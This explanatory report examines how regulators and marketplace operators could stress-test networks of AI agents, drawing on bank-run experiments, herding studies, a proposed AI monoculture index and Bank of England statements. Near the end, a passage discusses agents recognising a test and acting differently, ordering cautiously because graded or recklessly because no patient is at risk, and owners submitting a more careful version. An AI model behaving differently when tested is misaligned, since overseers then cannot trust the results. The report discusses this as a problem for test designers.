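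The 120 hospitals normally order 100 boxes of gloves each and could manage with 80. The test then introduces a shock, a simulated warehouse fire that cuts the suppliers' stock from 12,000 boxes to 9,600, exactly enough for every hospital to get 80. The agents react over several rounds. After each round, they see the remaining stock and the new prices, and can order more.

The operator then measures the collective outcome by counting the hospitals that run short. If one agent orders 160 boxes to be safe, another hospital gets none. Ten such agents can therefore leave ten hospitals without gloves, which counts as a market-wide failure. Tested alone, each of these agents would have bought enough gloves within its spending limit.

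Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. If 300 independent runs produced no market-wide failure, the operator could say with 95% confidence that this shock causes such a failure at most about 1% of the time. The result would apply only to these versions of the agents and this kind of shock.

The operator would then change the share of agents on each model and the safeguards, such as a cap on order size, and run the test again. Five model mixes and four sets of safeguards make 20 combinations, which at 300 runs each is 6,000 runs. If each run has 200 agents acting in ten rounds, the agents would make 12 million decisions in total. At one cent per decision, the test would cost $120,000, which a large marketplace could afford once but might not want to pay after every model update.

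### Investors that learn and investors that reason

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, ran a simpler experiment on the same kind of problem. Fifty investors hold shares in a fund. Twenty never act, and AI agents play the other thirty. Each agent either redeems its share, which pays 1 immediately, or stays. If W investors redeem, staying pays

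(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ measures how well the fund's investments do. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash, and the investors who stay bear that cost.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if all 29 other agents do. Staying and redeeming pay the same when 20 others redeem, so an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In theory, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77. Between these values, either outcome can sustain itself.

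The experiment compared two kinds of agent. Some used Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. The others were copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, which reasoned through a written description of the game. An agent of either kind playing alone switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, as it should. The two kinds behaved differently only when thirty agents played together.

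Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning agents 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each. The agents learned to act as a group, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that the fund either did well, with probability θ, or defaulted and paid nothing to those who had stayed. The average payoff was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should not have changed its behaviour. But the Q-learning agents redeemed far more often, even when θ was above 0.77, where staying pays better on average whatever the others do.

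The way they learn explains this. After each choice, an agent updates its estimate of what that choice is worth:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent correctly values staying at 1.6 when the others stay. Five defaults in a row would lower its estimate to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The agent then stays only when it experiments, so it rarely discovers its mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again. A default affects every investor who stayed, so many agents can learn the same wrong lesson at once.

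The language model's copies hardly reacted to the risk of default, because they calculated average payoffs, but they coordinated poorly. All thirty received the same prompt, yet for intermediate values of θ some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, some assumed that the other copies would choose what was best for everyone, while some assumed that the other copies would play safe. These stated assumptions matched their choices, although a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached a decision.

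The copies coordinated better when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. They all then reasoned that an investor should redeem if its estimate fell below a certain threshold, and the number of redemptions closely matched the theory's prediction. The Q-learning agents again redeemed too often when they received noisy estimates.

A regulator therefore cannot test "AI investors" in general, because the outcome depends on how the agents work and what information they receive. The main experiments also did not mix the two kinds of agent. A real market would contain both, and cautious Q-learning agents might trigger withdrawals by language-model agents that would otherwise stay.

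### Language models that herd less than people

Evidence on the other side comes from a US Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset. Each trader received a private hint about whether the asset was worth a lot or a little, and could see what earlier traders had done. Herding meant ignoring the hint to follow the market. Hansen and Lee gave the traders' instructions to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results.

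| Behaviour | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the trader's own information | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that ignored it because of earlier trades | About 20% | 0–9% |

When the language models did ignore their own information, they tended to trade against the market's direction. They sometimes followed their hints even when earlier trades contained better information, which cost them profit.

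These results depended on the wording of the instructions. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models did take account of earlier trades where that was profitable, though they still tended not to follow the crowd. In another version, a red signal meant the asset was probably valuable and a green signal meant it probably was not. The models then made very few rational decisions, apparently because they had learned the colours' usual associations from human writing. A stress test that replaced a firm's own instructions with neutral ones could therefore give the wrong answer.

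In another experiment, reported in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), human traders repeatedly produced price bubbles, while language models generally traded much closer to the asset's underlying value and varied less in their behaviour.

Neither result settles the question of correlated failure. Suppose a hundred funds use the same model to analyse a company's accounts, the model misreads them, and all hundred funds sell. No fund has copied another, so they haven't herded by the Federal Reserve study's definition, but the price falls as it would if they had. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this "monoculture" problem to later research. Their study is good evidence that language models are less prone to imitation than people, but imitation is only one reason many traders might sell at once.

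In 2026, Microsoft researchers looked for vulnerabilities in a live internal platform with more than 100 agents running on different models. They found that some risks emerge only when agents interact, and that one agent's reliability does not predict how the network will behave. In the company's earlier experiments with a marketplace of agents, the agents quickly shared information and coordinated, but failures spread just as quickly. Microsoft could test the live platform because it controlled the system. A marketplace operator would first need the consent of everyone whose agents took part, or a rule requiring them to allow the test.

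### An index of monoculture

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a Macroprudential AI Stress Test for finance. Regulators would measure how similar firms' models are, simulate an error that affects all of them at once, and include second-round effects. Firms whose models were highly correlated would have to hold extra capital. Between tests, regulators would track an AI Monoculture Index:

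AMI = φ × ρ × β.

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of investing institutions that use AI | 0.70 | Growing similarity between US investors' portfolios |
| ρ | Weight of the error that all AI systems share, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | Returns differ less between pairs of AI-using investors than between other pairs |
| β | Share of a pricing error that feeds into the asset's real value | 0.28 | How long prices stay away from estimates of real value |

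The last term, *performative feedback*, refers to predictions that help make themselves true. If AI traders wrongly judge a company to be weak and sell its shares, lenders may charge it more to borrow, which does weaken it. With β at 0.28, a price 10 below the company's value would pull that value down by 2.8.

On these estimates, the index is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.12. It would halve if firms used more varied models and ρ fell to 0.30, and it would be zero if any of the three factors were zero.

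Meng and Chen call ρ a correlation but use it as a weight in their equations. If shared and individual errors are equally large, the correlation between two AI systems' errors is ρ², which is 0.36 when ρ is 0.60. A regulator who measured a correlation of 0.36 and entered it as ρ would get an index of 0.07 instead of 0.12.

The index also leaves out part of the formula it comes from. In the full model, AI multiplies the worst market losses by

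M = 1/(1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′.

Here λ′ is the price impact, or how far a given volume of trade moves the price. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, so M is between 1.18 and 1.54, and AI makes the worst losses 18% to 54% larger. A regulator cannot work out M from the index without knowing λ′.

Their account of λ′ is also inconsistent. They define it as the inverse of market depth, so a low value should mean a deep market that can absorb large sales. Yet they describe a fall in λ′ as a loss of depth, and in their formula a fall in λ′ increases risk. This inconsistency would need to be resolved before a regulator based capital requirements on the formula.

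The formulas are theoretical, and the numbers come from indirect evidence. The portfolio data are quarterly, so they cannot show herding within a day. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their method for estimating β cannot separate performative feedback from investors' ordinary learning. They infer φ from the similarity of portfolios instead of counting the firms that use AI.

They also simulated 500 institutions over about 20 years, with settings chosen to reproduce typical movements in US share prices. The largest market fall was 13.8% when adoption and similarity were low and 39.8% when both were high. The simulated traders follow the model's own equations, so the simulation tests whether the theory is coherent but gives no direct evidence about the agents that firms use.

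### Whether circuit breakers would work

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both of the Federal Reserve System, develop a broader theory in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Lee also co-wrote the study of herding. For a single agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action affects. They then consider a fleet of agents built on one model.

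Adding agents to the fleet dilutes independent mistakes, but a fault in the shared model causes correlated failures, which do more damage as the fleet grows. Errors can also spread from agent to agent. If each faulty agent misleads 0.5 others on average, one initial fault produces two faulty agents in total, counting the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). At 0.9 the total is ten, and above one the fault can spread through much of the network. Dividing the network into separate parts limits this spread, but a fault in the shared model can still affect every part.

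Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and circuit breakers cannot lower the probability of an irreversible system-wide disaster, and that only measures taken beforehand can, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model. Their proof assumes that no monitor can intercept the irreversible action. This is realistic when a payment settles instantly and the criminal who receives it disappears, but less so when prices fall over an hour, because a halt could still prevent most of the damage. The numbers in the monograph are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the theory to real data as the main unsolved problem.

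A stress test could show which kind of harm a particular market faces. In the glove shortage, each doubled order leaves one hospital without gloves. If the marketplace stopped all glove orders after five doubled ones, and staff shared out the remaining stock before trading resumed, panic buying would leave at most five hospitals without gloves. If staff didn't share out the stock, the halt itself would leave hospitals without gloves.

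Safeguards can also backfire. In Meng and Chen's simulation, rules that slowed trading made the market less stable because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders could not replace them. Limiting how far firms could rely on AI instead of human judgement reduced volatility by 26%. Requiring more varied models helped only modestly, but that rule capped ρ at 0.5, not far below its estimated value of 0.60. In a separate comparison, reducing ρ from 0.7 to 0.3, with some change in adoption, cut the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08.

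### The charge of "wait and see"

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. The committee recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, which lawmakers published later that month (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Bank agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI. It planned to include AI scenarios in its existing tests and was working with other countries to simulate herding, but it did not promise a separate AI stress test. Its evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened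 the whole system, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

By the end of June, Breeden was arguing more broadly that regulators must ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. She wanted simulations to explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' goals could include public objectives such as stability, and whether markets need new circuit breakers. The need for new circuit breakers is still a research question, although press coverage of her speech (Seers, 2026) listed market-wide kill switches among the measures under consideration.

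The simulations she mentioned are part of a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place AI agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers, some following fixed rules and others using language models. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to limits, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing, and it does not appear to have published any results since.

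Project Logos should help regulators decide what to look for, such as whether agents with different instructions still sell at the same time if they share a model. But its AI portfolio managers are built for research. To learn how British funds' agents would behave in a crisis, a regulator would have to test the agents the funds actually use, with the funds' own instructions and data. With its research, the Bank has answered the charge that it is only waiting, but it does not appear to have asked any firm to submit agents for a joint test.

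The Bank has some time to do so. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

### What finance has and other sectors lack

Financial stress tests rely on balance sheets, which record what each firm owns and owes. A regulator can use them to calculate how one firm's losses affect its lenders. Most other sectors have nothing similar. The operator of the hospital marketplace knows who ordered what, but not how many gloves each hospital has in stock or which hospitals would lend supplies to one another. It would have to collect this information before it could simulate a shortage.

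There is also no agreed measure of loss. Banks' losses can be added up in money, but it is hard to compare a hospital that has no drip sets with one that has overpaid for gloves. The operator could report separate totals, such as the days hospitals went without an essential item and the amount they overspent, but someone would still have to decide how much overspending is acceptable to prevent one day's shortage. Banks can also hold extra capital against losses, whereas Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no equivalent buffer for harm from agents.

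Choosing the participants is also harder. The Bank of England could cover most of the gilt market with about 50 firms, but nobody has a list of the agents on the open internet. Even a test of every agent registered on the marketplace would leave out hospitals that order by phone during a shortage, and their orders could empty the same warehouses.

The results would go out of date quickly. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took 17 months, and in that time developers might replace the hospital agents' models about a dozen times. The operator would do better to keep the test environment running and repeat a small set of scenarios whenever a model changed. It could save the full set of 6,000 runs for larger changes, such as a new trading rule.

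Agents may also recognise a test. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A hospital's agent might notice that every supplier's stock is a round number and conclude that the shortage is not real. It might then order cautiously because it expects someone to grade it, or recklessly because no patient is at risk.

To make it harder for the agents to recognize the test, the operator could use recorded trading data and include many ordinary days before the shock. It could also check whether the agents' orders on those days resemble the ones they place in real trading. A mismatch would be a warning, but a match would not prove that the agents respond to the simulated crisis as they would to a real one, since the crisis itself might reveal the test.

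Their owners could cheat too, by submitting a more careful version than the one they use. The operator could compare the two versions' cryptographic signatures, but with rented models this check has the same weakness as the short-lived identities described earlier.

### Where a first test could start

A marketplace for a single industry is probably the easiest place to begin. Its operator knows the participants, already has the trading data and can make the test a condition of registration. But the operator has a conflict of interest and would be tempted to choose mild shocks, so a regulator or an association of hospitals could choose the scenarios and publish the results while the operator ran the software. If the same suppliers sold through several marketplaces, a regulator would also have to combine the tests.

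Payments are another candidate for stress-testing, because consumers' agents still mostly recommend purchases and leave the final step to a person. The Bank of England is leading a public-private partnership to design Britain's next generation of retail payment systems, including support for payments by agents, so a test could influence the design before agents make many payments.

One stress test could simulate an outage in which a payment system refuses payments from 100,000 agents and each agent retries every ten seconds. Together they would send 10,000 requests a second. If the system can handle only 2,000, the retries could keep it overloaded even after engineers fix the original fault. If the agents instead retried once a minute, at staggered times, they would send about 1,700 requests a second, which the system could handle.

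Power grids have a clear physical limit because supply and demand must match at every moment, and grid operators have the authority to keep them in balance. If agents in 100,000 homes all started charging a car at 7 kilowatts when the price dropped, they would add 700 megawatts of demand at once. If each car needed an hour and the agents spread the charging evenly over four hours, they would add only 175 megawatts. The grid operator could simulate both cases, but it would have difficulty getting the companies that supply household agents to take part, because it usually has no contract with them. It would need a regulator, or the electricity retailers that set the prices, to compel them.

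Few of these organisations have experience testing AI models. Breeden suggests that central banks draw on the model testing done by government AI security institutes. An institute could help a grid or marketplace operator judge whether the agents had realised they were being tested. The operator's own engineers could judge whether the simulated shortage or outage was realistic.
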